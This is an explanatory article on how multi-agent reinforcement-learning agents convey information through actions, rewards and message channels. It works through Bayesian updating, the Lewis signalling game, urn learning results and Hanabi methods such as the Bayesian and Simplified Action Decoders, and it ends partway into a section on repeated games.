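# How learning agents inform one another through actions, rewards and messages

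## What does it mean for one agent's action to inform another?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes part of what happens, chooses an action, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour over time to collect more reward. One agent's action is also evidence for the others, because it can reveal what the agent has seen, what its goal is or what it will probably do next. Designers sometimes give agents a channel for sending messages, but agents can also inform one another without one. Much of the theory comes from philosophers, economists and biologists who were studying language, markets and animals.

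Two robots in a warehouse with a north bay and a south bay are enough to illustrate most of the ideas. Every morning a truck pulls up at one of the bays, north and south equally often. One robot, the scout, has a camera on the yard. The other, the follower, cannot see the yard but can watch which way the scout drives before setting off. A robot earns one point if it arrives at the bay with the truck and nothing otherwise. The camera's view is the scout's private observation, which means something one agent has seen and the others have not.

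The scout's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Suppose it drives north with probability 0.9 when the truck is north and 0.1 when the truck is south. An occasional wrong turn need not be a fault, since learning agents sometimes try an action that looks worse to find out whether it is.

Researchers usually model such a situation as a partially observable stochastic game. In the version described in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), the environment is in some state at each step and all agents act at once. The state and the joint action (all the agents' actions together) determine the probabilities of the next state and of each agent's reward, and each agent then receives its own observation. An agent's policy can depend only on its own past observations, actions and rewards. Observations differ between environments,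 and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that they may or may not include the other agents' actions. The follower can learn from the scout's turn only because the example lets it see that turn. If all agents receive the same reward, called a common reward, the game is purely cooperative and is known as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

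### Updating on an action

Before the scout moves, the follower can only give the north bay a probability of 0.5. Then the scout drives north. Bayes' rule weighs each possibility by how probable it made the action that the follower saw:

P(truck north | scout drives north) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The follower's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A drive south would have lowered it to 0.1. By copying the scout, the follower finds the truck on nine mornings in ten instead of five.

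The calculation also depends on what the scout would have done if the truck had been elsewhere. Suppose a new routine sends the scout north nine times in ten wherever the truck is. The scout behaves as before when the truck is north, but a drive north now leaves the follower's probability that the truck is north at 0.5, because the scout would probably have gone north anyway. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) makes this dependence explicit. The acting agent follows a deterministic rule that all the players know, so when they see an action, they rule out any private observation for which the rule would have produced a different one. What they believe next therefore also depends on the "counterfactual actions", which are those the rule prescribes for private observations the agent did not have. *Simplified Action Decoder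 for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts this more simply, saying that an observer has to understand why an agent took an action to work out what the action implies about the world.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The follower starts with one bit of uncertainty about the truck's bay. After seeing either move by the scout, the follower assigns probability 0.9 to one bay and 0.1 to the other, which leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The scout's action therefore gives the follower about 0.53 bits of information about the truck's bay.

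The same number can also be calculated by looking only at the acting agent. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) studies an agent, Alice, who knows the goal of the current episode, and an observer, Bob, who must guess it by watching her. The paper averages Alice's policies over all the goals, then measures how far her policy for each goal departs from that average. The scout's average policy is to go north half the time, and its departure from that average is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), again 0.53 bits. If an agent acts the same way whatever it knows, the mutual information is zero and no observer can beat chance. Otherwise, the mutual information is the most Bob can learn about the goal from Alice's actions, though Strouse and colleagues note that an observer with limited computing power may learn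 less.

An action can also carry a positive number of bits without changing any decision. If the truck comes north on only one morning in twenty and the scout's policy stays the same, seeing the scout drive north raises the follower's belief that the truck comes north from 0.05 to about 0.32. The action still carries about 0.12 bits on average, but the south bay remains the better choice whatever the scout does, so a follower that chooses only once would earn just as much without watching the scout.

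### The wrong idea of a policy

Neither calculation of mutual information includes the follower's beliefs about the scout's policy, but the follower's success depends heavily on them. Suppose the follower expects the 0.9 and 0.1 policy, but a software error has reversed the scout's steering, so the scout now drives away from the truck nine times in ten. The mutual information is still 0.53 bits. When the follower sees the scout drive north, it assigns the north bay a probability of 0.9, although the correct probability is 0.1. By copying the scout, it finds the truck one morning in ten, much less often than it would by guessing. If the scout instead turns at random, the follower becomes just as confident without justification, but it finds the truck half the time, which is no better than guessing.

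The opposite mistake is to treat an informative scout as a random one. The follower then stays at 0.5 and misses what it could have learned, but it isn't misled. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) deliberately trains agents to make this assumption. Its main test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour or rank. If a partner reveals that a card is green, the card is green, even if the partner chose the hint at random. Hu and colleagues call this grounded information, since the rules of the game guarantee it. If the players have a convention of naming a colour only when the card is playable, the same hint also means "playable", but only to someone who knows the convention. So an action can reveal facts whoever performs it, but the choice of that action over another has meaning only in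 light of the policy that produced it, and an observer needs knowledge of that policy to interpret the choice.

Foerster and colleagues train their agents centrally, so every agent has access to the others' policies. A follower without this access could estimate the scout's policy by counting how often the scout drove each way for each location of the truck. If the scout is still learning, the counts go out of date, because its policy today may differ from its policy last month.

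### Cues and signals

So far the scout drives to the truck because its own points are there, and it would drive the same way in an empty warehouse. Its behaviour is a cue, meaning that it informs an observer although nothing shaped it for that purpose. Once the scout is given a share of the follower's points and keeps learning, it might start to turn earlier, where the follower can see it, or stop making experimental wrong turns on mornings when the follower is watching. If it learned these habits because they helped the follower and so earned the scout reward, they are signals, meaning behaviour that an agent chose or acquired because of the information it gives an observer.

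Biologists draw a similar line. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, defines a signal as an act that evolved because of its effect on others and that works because the receiver's response evolved to be affected by it. With a cue, only the receiver has adapted, as when an animal reacts to a predator's height. If only the sender's behaviour evolved for its effect, it is coercion, and Smit's example is a push. *Why language really is not a communication system* discusses a fourfold version that adds accidents. For learning agents, training takes the place of natural selection, so the question is whether a behaviour's effect on an observer's knowledge helped to produce it. Counting bits cannot answer this, because a cue can carry more information than a signal. Observers also often see only the behaviour and not its history, which is part of why tests for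 communication are hard to design.

Cues can turn into signals. In the standard account of teeth-baring in dogs, as Smit describes it, a dog bares its teeth when it is about to bite, other dogs that notice can flee or threaten back in time, and selection on both sides then turns the movement into a threat display. Similar changes have occurred in simulations. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, receivers reacted to when an agent returned to the nest and how long it stayed, though neither behaviour had at first been selected as a signal. Selection then made both into reliable signals of where food was. Signalling by amplitude evolved more slowly, because it had no existing behaviour to build on and needed sender and receiver to change together. In *From Cues to Signals* (Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues, 2014), digital predators rapidly evolved to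 respond to cues from their prey, which could evolve a misleading appearance. When an observer learns to read a cue, the observed agent gains a reason to change it.

### Actions, rewards and messages

An ordinary action informs an observer that can see the action or its effects. Strouse and colleagues give the example of a robot whose actions are the torques on its joints. An observer cannot see the torques, so it has to learn from the robot's positions instead. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) treats this as a communication channel, in which a controller encodes a message in its actions and a receiver decodes it from the resulting states. The environment can reduce how much information gets through. Suppose the follower sees only which bay the scout ends up in, and blocked aisles divert one drive in five to the other bay. The scout then ends up at the truck's bay with probability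 0.74 instead of 0.9, and the information falls from 0.53 bits to about 0.17. The follower also needs to know what else the scout was reacting to. If the scout avoids wet floors and the follower cannot see the floor, the follower cannot tell whether a turn away from the truck was only to avoid a puddle.

Rewards carry information because an agent's reward can depend on what the others do. Suppose the follower cannot see the scout, but a robot loses a tenth of a point as soon as the other one enters its bay. If the follower is waiting in the north bay and loses a tenth of a point, it can conclude that the scout has come north and, by the same update as before, that the truck is probably there. This works only if the scout's actions affect the follower's reward, the follower knows how they affect it, and the follower observes the reward in time to act on it. The inference would be weaker if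 a passing forklift could trigger the same penalty. It would also be weaker in a larger team, because the reward would then depend on the moves of many agents.

Dedicated messages travel over a message channel, a set of symbols that agents can send and that affect nothing except what the receiver observes. For example, the scout might have a lamp that it can light green or blue. The follower has to see the lamp and know the scout's rule for using it. A follower that knows the scout earns points at the truck can guess that the scout tends to drive towards it, but it cannot work out in the same way that green means north. An advantage of messages is that sending them does not interfere with anything else. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) reviews 29 publications and finds that communication through actions avoids the bandwidth and computation that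 explicit messages require, but is often ambiguous, since observers must tell deliberate signals from the ordinary effects of work. It can also lead to worse policies, because one action has to serve both the task and the observer.

Two agents can also learn the same thing without either informing the other. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) lists "common uncontrollable features" as a source of information separate from direct and indirect communication. If a bell rings throughout the warehouse whenever the truck is north, both robots will drive north, and anyone who looks only at the correlation might think one was following the other.

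### The Lewis signalling game

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis described a game in which players communicate only through messages. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) analyses a version in which nature picks a state, and the sender sees it and sends a signal. (In this literature, any symbol counts as a signal, whether or not it informs.) The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and picks an act. Each state has exactly one right act, and both players get 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 if not, so their interests coincide completely.

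In the warehouse the states are the truck's two bays, the signals are the two colours of the lamp, and the acts are the follower's two destinations. The scout no longer drives anywhere. It has four fixed rules to choose from (green for north and blue for south, the reverse, always green, always blue) and the follower has four as well, which makes sixteen combinations. An equilibrium is a combination in which neither player can do better by changing its own rule alone. These four combinations show what can happen when both bays are equally likely:

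| Outcome | Scout's rule | Follower's rule | Information in the lamp | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling system | green if north, blue if south | north on green, south on blue | 1 bit | 1 |
| Signalling system, colours swapped | blue if north, green if south | north on blue, south on green | 1 bit | 1 |
| Pooling equilibrium | always green | always north | 0 bits | ½ |
| Crossed rules, no equilibrium | green if north, blue if south | south on green, north on blue | 1 bit | 0 |

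The two signalling systems are equally good. Whichever the robots settle on is a convention, a shared way of reading actions that works because partners follow it and could have been different. In the pooling equilibrium, the scout ignores the truck and the follower ignores the lamp, and neither has a reason to stop while the other continues. The robots lose less by pooling as the odds grow more uneven. If the truck came north on nineteen mornings in twenty, always driving north would give an expected payoff of 0.95 with no communication at all. Skyrms stresses that the signalling systems, besides their higher payoff, are strict equilibria, meaning that any player who changes strategy alone does worse. In the pooling equilibrium, a scout that always shows green could switch to always showing blue and lose nothing. Still, learners do not always reach a signalling system.

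The players gain nothing under the crossed rules, although the lamp carries a full bit of information. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, use a similar case to distinguish two kinds of content. A signal's informational content is the probability of each state given the signal, which depends only on the states' prior probabilities and the sender's rule. Functional content exists only where a selection process keeps the system at an equilibrium, and it depends on which states make the receiver's response benefit both players. Under the crossed rules, the lamp's signal has informational content but no functional content.

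Partly pooling equilibria also exist, but not in this smallest game with equal odds and shared interests. A scout that showed the right colour with probability 0.9 would be partly informative, but as long as the follower trusts the lamp, the scout does better by always showing the right colour. Partly pooling equilibria can arise when there is a third bay. Suppose the scout shows green when the truck is in the first bay, blue when it is in either of the others, and never red. The follower goes to the first bay on green and to the third on blue or red. The pair then finds the truck two times in three. The lamp supplies about 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the bay. Neither robot can do better by changing its rule alone, because the scout has no colour that would send the follower to the second bay, and the follower cannot tell the second bay from the third.

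Two states are enough to show how an action can inform another agent when their interests diverge. Shea and colleagues describe a mating game in which males are of high or low quality. All males want to mate, but females want only high-quality males. Displaying lowers a high-quality male's payoff by a quarter of a point and a low-quality male's by half a point. At one equilibrium, every high-quality male displays, as do a third of the low-quality males, and females accept half of the males that display. A male that does not display is then certainly of low quality, while one that displays is equally likely to be of either quality.

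## Do agents that share a reward learn to signal through their moves?

Agents with a common reward have no reason to hide anything from one another, but they still have to find a code before they can share what they know. In the Lewis game, very simple learners can find one. Suppose the scout keeps two urns, one for mornings when the truck is north and one for mornings when it is south, and each urn starts with a green ball and a blue ball. The scout draws a ball from the urn for that morning's bay and lights its lamp in the ball's colour. The follower has one urn for each lamp colour, and each starts with a "north" ball and a "south" ball. It draws from the urn that matches the lamp and drives to the bay named on the ball. Both robots then put their balls back. If the follower finds the truck, each robot also adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from. If the follower doesn't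 find the truck, they add nothing.

*Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) proved that these learners end up with a perfect code if both bays are equally likely. With probability 1, the share of successful rounds approaches 100% as the game continues, and the robots are equally likely to settle on either of the two signalling systems.

A single success is enough to start the process. Suppose on the first try the truck is north, the scout shows green and the follower drives north. The scout's north urn now holds two green balls and one blue, and the follower's green urn holds two north balls and one south. The next time the truck is south, the follower will drive south with probability 1/3 if the lamp is green and 1/2 if it is blue. Blue will therefore tend to gain balls faster than green in the scout's south urn, even though the robots' only success so far was with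 green. The overall chance of success has risen from 0.5 to 37/72, or about 0.514.

The proof tracks Q = (north-green × south-blue) − (north-blue × south-green), where "north-green" is the share of all the scout's balls that are green and in the north urn, and so on. Q is zero when both urns have the same mix of colours, so that the lamp carries no information. If Q is not zero, learning on average pushes it further from zero. Accidental correlations therefore tend to grow, which makes babbling, an outcome in which messages are unrelated to the facts and are ignored, unstable for these learners.

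The theorem concerns the long run, and some pairs take a long time to approach a signalling system. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the two-state game 1,000 times. After a million rounds, three runs still had success rates below 80 per cent, although these too eventually approached a signalling system.

### More than two states

With a third bay, the same learners can get permanently stuck with a partly pooling code, in which two of the three bays share a colour. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, studied any number of equally likely states and any number of signals. They proved that the expected payoff rises on average and converges, but that the final code may be imperfect.

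Barrett measured how often this happens, counting a run as a failure if its success rate was below 80 per cent after a million rounds. The failure rate was 9.6 per cent with three states and three signals, 21.9 per cent with four of each and 59.4 per cent with eight. Running longer made little difference, since 19 of 100 four-state runs still failed after 100 million rounds. All the systems did better than chance, so even the failed runs had learned partial codes.

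Agents reach a perfect code less often when some states are more likely than others. When one of three states occurred 60 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent each, only 12 of Barrett's 100 runs reached a perfect code, compared with 92 of 100 when the states were equally likely. Most of the remaining runs settled at a success rate of 80 per cent, because the agents in those runs had little to gain from a separate signal for a state that seldom occurred.

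Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, traces the problem to the basic rule, under which the scout uses only the urn for the bay it has just seen and so ignores whether a colour already stands for another bay. Shearer's alternative gives the scout one urn for each colour, filled with balls labelled with bays. The scout goes through the colours in a fixed order, draws a ball from each urn and shows the first colour whose ball matches the right bay. If no ball matches, it stays silent. Once the green urn has filled with balls for the first bay, the scout rarely shows green for any other bay, which leaves the remaining colours for the other bays. The follower chooses its destination by a similar procedure.

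Shearer proves that this rule reaches a perfect code with probability 1 for any number of states, however unequal their probabilities, as long as there are as many signals as states. In 10,000 simulated runs with five states of unequal probability, 99.1 per cent had a chance of success above 99.9 per cent after ten million rounds.

Smaller changes also help. When Barrett's learners removed a ball after each failure as well as adding one after each success, the success rate of four-state runs rose from 78.1 to 99.2 per cent. Removing two balls per failure lowered it to 76 per cent, because the penalties also erased useful habits. Extra signals reduced failures too. With three states, 12 per cent of 200 runs failed when there were three signals, 1.5 per cent when there were four and none when there were five. *Generalizing Lewis Signaling Games* finds that players who change strategy only after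 repeated failure reach a signalling system with probability 1 for all sizes of the game, with one exception. In the simulations in *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*, children copy their parents' signals, and occasional copying errors move the population out of imperfect codes that would otherwise be stable. The partial failures therefore depend on how the agents learn, since the game always contains a perfect code.

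### The joint exploration problem

Agents that use neural networks often fail to develop a code. As in the pooling equilibrium, one agent gains nothing by signalling with the lamp until the other attends to it, and the other gains nothing by attending until the lamp is informative. Researchers call this a joint exploration problem, because two agents have to find matching behaviours at about the same time.

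The urn learners escape because even a weak correlation gives them a slight advantage. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in other tasks a weak correlation gives no advantage. If there is a single best way to act without messages, a listener should ignore any speaker whose messages are close to random. When the truck comes north on only one morning in twenty, for example, the follower does best to drive south every day unless the lamp is right more than 95 per cent of the time, so a scout whose signals improve from 50 to 90 per cent accuracy gets no extra reward. Designers often reward agents for varied behaviour to help them explore, but this also pushes the speaker back towards random messages.

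Eccles and colleagues tried to give each agent a reason to start communicating before the other had learned anything. They added two auxiliary losses, which are penalties that training reduces while pursuing its main objective. One encourages positive signalling, which means that an agent's messages depend statistically on its observations or actions. The other encourages positive listening, which means that the messages an agent receives change its behaviour.

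For the speaker, training minimises

−λH(m) + (H(m | x) − H*)²

H(m) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the speaker's messages over all situations, and H(m | x) is the entropy that remains once the speaker's own history x is known. The weight λ balances the two terms. The loss is low if the speaker uses all its symbols about equally often overall but fairly predictably in any one situation. Maximising the mutual information H(m) − H(m | x) led to poor solutions, probably because its gradients become infinite as the speaker approaches a deterministic rule, so Eccles and colleagues chose a target H*, typically half the largest possible entropy.

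The listener's loss rewards it when its action probabilities differ greatly from those it would have if zeros replaced all the messages. Neither loss favours a useful code, since a speaker could report irrelevant facts and a listener could react to messages in harmful ways. The losses are meant only to get the agents to use the channel, after which the common reward can shape the code.

The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The speaker saw one digit and sent one of 20 symbols, the listener saw another digit and chose one of 19 possible sums, and both earned 1 if the sum was right. The second, called Treasure Hunt, took place in four tunnels. One agent could find the treasure easily but could not reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search at length. At each step they could send one of five symbols. This table gives the share of 50 runs in which the agents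 learned to communicate usefully:

| Auxiliary losses | Adding digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Positive listening | 88% | 64% |
| Positive signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

Without the losses, the digit agents ended with an average reward of 0.1, the same as they could earn without communicating. The order in which the agents improved also fits the explanation. At intervals during training, Eccles and colleagues calculated how much each agent could gain by making the best use of the channel. With the listening loss alone, the speaker's possible gain rose first and the listener's followed. With the signalling loss alone, the listener's rose first.

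Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener produced no successful runs in the digit task. A speaker can influence a listener with messages unrelated to the digit it sees, so this reward did not push the speaker towards a code for the digits.

In Treasure Hunt, even successful pairs often settled on a code that only partly identified the treasure's location. In the median run with both losses, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and then kept reporting whether the treasure was there, leaving its partner to search the other three. The partner acted on these reports. When the experimenters replaced the messages with a constant symbol for that tunnel, the partner reached it after 36 steps on average instead of 101. The losses helped the pair start communicating but did not lead them to the best code.

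### Training through a message channel

In these experiments, the speakers learned to send messages as they would learn any other action, by trying symbols and seeing what reward followed. Jakob Foerster and three co-authors introduced this method in 2016 as Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning, along with an alternative in which training passes information directly from receiver to sender. According to Eccles and colleagues, simple versions of the reward-only method perform poorly, which led many researchers to adopt the alternative.

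Suppose the scout's lamp can have any brightness m. The scout's neural network sets m using its adjustable parameters θ, and the follower's network has a loss L that is large when the follower drives to the wrong bay. The chain rule of calculus gives

dL/dθ = dL/dm × dm/dθ

The follower's network supplies the first factor, which measures how the loss would change if the lamp were slightly brighter. The scout's network supplies the second. The product of the two factors shows how to adjust each of the scout's parameters to help the follower. From the reward alone, the scout would learn whether a morning went well, but not whether a different brightness would have made it go better.

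Training agents with gradients takes an extra technique when their messages are made of separate symbols, because a symbol can't be changed by a small amount. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the scores of the available symbols, picks the symbol with the highest score, and uses a smooth approximation of that choice to calculate gradients.

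These gradients make learning easier but require access to both networks during training. Eccles and colleagues argue that the method effectively treats several agents as one. According to Foerster and colleagues, it works only if messages do not affect the environment. When the scout drives north, its move affects the follower's loss through the rules of the warehouse, which the training program usually cannot differentiate, so agents that signal through ordinary moves need another way to learn.

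### Hanabi

Hanabi became a standard test for this problem because players must communicate a great deal without a message channel. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. The players work together to build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

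On each turn a player does one of three things:

- It can play a card. If the card comes next on its pile, the team scores a point. If not, the team loses one of three lives, and the game ends when all three are gone.
- It can discard a card, which earns back a hint token if the team has spent any.
- It can spend one of the team's eight hint tokens to name a colour or rank and point out all the partner's matching cards. At least one card has to match.

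After playing or discarding a card, a player draws a new one. Completing a pile also earns back a hint token. Once someone draws the last card, each player has one more turn. A perfect score is 25.

A hint conveys a lot even when taken literally, since pointing out the red cards also shows that the others are not red. But players have only eight tokens, so they gain a lot from conventions that give a hint further meaning. Conventions can give a discard further meaning too. Suppose Ann always gives a hint when she sees that her partner Bob holds a playable card. If she discards instead, Bob can conclude that he has none, although the discard itself revealed only a card from Ann's hand.

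### Updating the public belief

To draw such a conclusion, Bob needs to know what Ann would have done if he had held other cards. Ann needs to know what Bob will conclude, which depends on what he believes about her, and so on without end. Foerster and colleagues avoid this regress by using the public belief, which is the set of probabilities an observer would assign to the hidden facts if they knew the players' policies but saw only the public events. Every player can calculate it and get the same answer.

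If Ann acted only on the public belief, however, she would make no use of what she alone can see. Foerster and colleagues' Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) therefore works as if an outside coordinator, who sees only public events, gave Ann a table each turn with an action for every hand that Bob might hold. Ann looks up Bob's actual hand and takes the action listed for it. Bob knows the table but not his hand, so when he sees Ann's action, he can rule out every hand for which the table lists a different one.

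Suppose Bob's newest card is playable with probability 0.3, useless with probability 0.3 and worth keeping for later with probability 0.4. Ann follows the table, so she hints red if the card is playable, hints white if it is useless and otherwise discards a card of her own. If she discards, the probability that Bob's card is worth keeping rises from 0.4 to 1. If she instead followed a table in which she hints red for a playable card and discards in both other cases, the same discard would raise that probability only to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

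The players share a random seed before the game, and at every turn each of them uses it to generate the same table from the public information, so nobody has to send the table during play. This also resolves a conflict between exploring and communicating. Agents need to vary their actions to explore, but their actions are most informative when they follow a predictable rule. BAD chooses the table at random, but all players know which table was chosen, and each table is deterministic.

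### A small matrix game

Foerster and colleagues first tried the method on a game with two players and two turns. Each player receives one of two cards at random and sees only its own. The first player picks one of three actions. The second sees this action and also picks one of three. They share a reward that depends on both cards and both actions. They can earn the maximum only if the first player's action conveys information about its card.

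Some invented payoffs show why this is hard to learn. Call the first player's actions A, B and C. After B, the second player has a safe reply that earns 8 whatever the cards are. After A or C, it has to say whether the two cards match, and the players earn 10 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. The first player has nine possible tables, since it can take any of three actions with either card:

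| First player's table | Number of such tables | Does the action reveal its card? | Best average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with one card, C with the other | 2 | Yes | 10 |
| B with one card, A or C with the other | 4 | Yes | 9 |
| B with both cards | 1 | No | 8 |
| A with both cards, or C with both | 2 | No | 5 |

Early in training, a player that explores in the ordinary way tries A and C about equally often with either card. The second player can then only guess, so A and C earn 5 on average. B earns 8, so the players may well settle for it. Suppose the first player begins to favour A with one card and C with the other, and sticks to this pattern with probability p. A second player that trusts the pattern earns 10p on average. This is more than B earns only if p is above 0.8, a level the players may never reach.

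Under BAD, even a table chosen at random reveals the first player's card in six cases out of nine. The second player knows the table, so it knows when the action reveals the card, and it can start learning to use that information the first time such a table comes up.

Foerster and colleagues used their own payoffs to compare BAD with a policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely after they have led to high rewards. BAD's average score over 1,000 games was clearly higher. A version of BAD that reinforced the whole table instead of only the action taken did only slightly better, so most of the gain came from the public belief.

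### What the Bayesian Action Decoder achieved

Two-player Hanabi has about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of starting hands, far too many for BAD to update the probability of each pair exactly. It instead keeps separate probabilities for each card and estimates what an action implies by sampling hands, 3,000 at a time during training and 20,000 in the final tests.

BAD averaged 24.174 points over 100,000 games and achieved a perfect score in 58.6 per cent of them. FireFlower, the best program with hand-written rules, had averaged 23.37, and earlier learning agents had scored about nine points less than BAD. Only part of that gain came from the public belief. Foerster and colleagues also trained networks with memory that received the literal information from hints and card counts but made no explicit inferences from their partner's choices. The better version averaged 23.919 and played perfectly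 in 47.5 per cent of games. BAD scored about a quarter of a point more, which matters more than it may seem because both scores are close to the maximum of 25.

The trained agents gave hints meanings beyond their literal content. After a red or yellow hint, the partner's next move was to play its newest card in over 80 per cent of cases. This convention is efficient because players usually know least about their newest card. After a white or blue hint, the partner discarded its newest card in over a quarter of cases. Sometimes an agent tried to play a card that did not fit, giving up a life to inform its partner. Foerster and colleagues estimate that the agents got about 40 per cent of their information from conventions and the rest from literal hints and card counting. These conventions arose between agents that trained together, and agents from separate training runs often fail to understand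 each other.

### Removing the blur of exploration

*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* more directly addresses the conflict between exploring and communicating. While learning, agents sometimes explore by taking an action other than the greedy one, which they currently rate best. A partner who sees only the move cannot tell whether it was deliberate or exploratory.

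Suppose the warehouse scout's greedy action is always to drive towards the truck, but one time in five it explores by picking a bay at random. It then drives to the right bay with probability 0.9, and its move gives the follower only 0.53 bits about the truck's location. If the follower could also see which way the scout would have driven without exploring, it would receive the full bit, so exploration hides 0.47 bits.

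During training, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) shows each agent both the action its teammate took and the teammate's greedy action, the one it would have taken if it weren't exploring. The teammate can therefore explore while the others learn what its deliberate choices mean. After training, exploration stops and the two actions are the same, so the agents no longer need the extra input. The method requires a central training program with access to every agent's preferences, which independent learners in a real warehouse would not normally have. When it appeared in 2019, SAD achieved the best results of any learning method in the card game Hanabi for two to five players who had trained together.

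Other methods have since scored higher. In the four-player game, Wang and colleagues report an average of 24.91 for their Implicit Channel Protocol, compared with 23.81 for SAD. They give 24.96 for a 2020 program that combines hand-written conventions with search. Their own figure comes from the best of more than three training runs, so it does not show what a typical run would score.

### Building a channel out of moves

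The Implicit Channel Protocol turns certain moves into symbols. Wang and colleagues call these moves scouting actions: they mainly reveal information and have little or uniform effect on the rest of the game. Hints in Hanabi qualify because each uses one token, whatever it names. All the agents know a fixed map that assigns a message to each scouting action. When an agent decides to communicate, it chooses a message and takes the corresponding action, which the others decode. Treating these moves as a message channel lets gradients pass through it during training.

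In one version, the map between messages and actions is random from the start, and the agents learn what to send. In the other, the agents first practise with a real message channel. The designers then assign the learned messages to actions and train the agents further.

The best Hanabi agents used the second version with a map based on puzzles about guessing the colour of one's own hat. Suppose Ann wants to send the numbers 3, 6 and 5 to Bob, Carol and Dan, and all of them know how she derives each number from a player's cards. Ann adds the numbers, divides by 8 and announces the remainder, 6, through her choice of hint. Bob can see Carol's and Dan's cards, so he works out that their numbers are 6 and 5. His own number must then be 3, because no other number from 0 to 7 would give a total with a remainder of 6. Carol and Dan work out their numbers in the same way, so one hint delivers a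 different message to each of the three players.

The method is less useful with fewer players, because fewer of them receive each message. Foerster and colleagues note that codes of this kind essentially solve the five-player game but score only 17.8 with two players, so four-player results should not be compared with BAD's two-player score. The high score is also little evidence that agents would invent such a code, since the designers supplied the arithmetic and the agents learned what to send with it.

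Wang and colleagues also tested the random map, which leaves more for the agents to work out. In Guessing Numbers, each of three agents had a digit that only the others could see. Digits were made of seven segments, as on a digital clock. On its turn, an agent could guess its own digit or reveal whether one segment of another agent's digit was lit. The literal answer carries at most one bit, but the choice among 14 possible hints can carry up to log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits, which is more than enough to identify a digit. Agents using the protocol finished in 8.63 turns on average, compared with about 12.4 for agents trained without it. Both groups used three turns for guesses, so the average number of hints fell from about 9.4 to 5.6.

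In Revealing Goals, four agents had 50 steps to look for targets on a 5 × 5 grid that only their teammates could see. They could move or reveal a neighbouring square. With a random map, they scored 2.17 times as much as agents without the protocol. Both games contain actions that are convenient to use as symbols, and Wang and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to tasks that lack such actions.

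### Pursuit without hints

In a chase, nearly every move affects the outcome, so no action can serve mainly as a symbol. Grupen, Lee and Selman (*Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, 2022) studied pursuers that try to catch a faster evader. The pursuers see one another's positions but cannot send messages, and they are rewarded only for catching the evader. Each updates its own policy, without gradients from its teammates. Simple independent learning fails because untrained pursuers almost never catch the evader.

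Grupen and colleagues made the task easier at first by giving each pursuer examples of successful solo behaviour and letting the pursuers start out faster than the evader. They then gradually slowed the pursuers down. Teams trained this way could catch an evader while moving at half its speed. The comparison methods, some learned and some designed by hand, already failed when the pursuers moved at 80 per cent of the evader's speed.

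Grupen and colleagues also measured how strongly the pursuers' positions influenced their teammates' behaviour. The trained pursuers exchanged up to 0.375 bits per step on average, against at most 0.15 for the other methods. The researchers call this implicit signalling, but they use the term for any information that an agent's position gives its teammates. A pursuer may head for the best place to block the evader while its teammates fill the remaining gaps. Its position is then only a cue, which cannot be distinguished from a signal by measuring influence.

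## How much can an action say, and what does saying it cost?

When an agent can inform its partner only through ordinary moves, the most informative move is often not the one with the highest immediate reward. The Hanabi agents made this kind of sacrifice when they gave up a life to tell a partner something, as do agents that collide on purpose to send each other bits. Partners with a common reward do not need the sacrifice to make a signal credible, so they treat it simply as a loss to weigh against the reward the information will bring.

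*Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. A sender learns which of two equally likely messages its partner needs, then picks one of three actions worth 4, 3 and 0 points. The partner sees the action and guesses the message, and a correct guess earns both of them ζ points. If the sender always takes the 4-point action, the partner can only guess at random, and they earn 4 + ζ/2 on average. If the sender takes the 4-point action for one message and the 3-point action for the other, they earn 3.5 + ζ on average. Signalling lowers the average reward from the action by half a point, so it raises their total only if ζ is greater than 1.

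### Matching a partner who knows the future

In a longer game, the sender can inform its partner many times, and each signal can affect many later rewards. *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (Neyman, Gossner and Hernandez, 2006) studies a repeated game in which one player knows more than the other about a changing state and can pass on this knowledge during play. The same researchers introduced the idea in *Online Matching Pennies* (2003), which calls the players the prophet and the follower.

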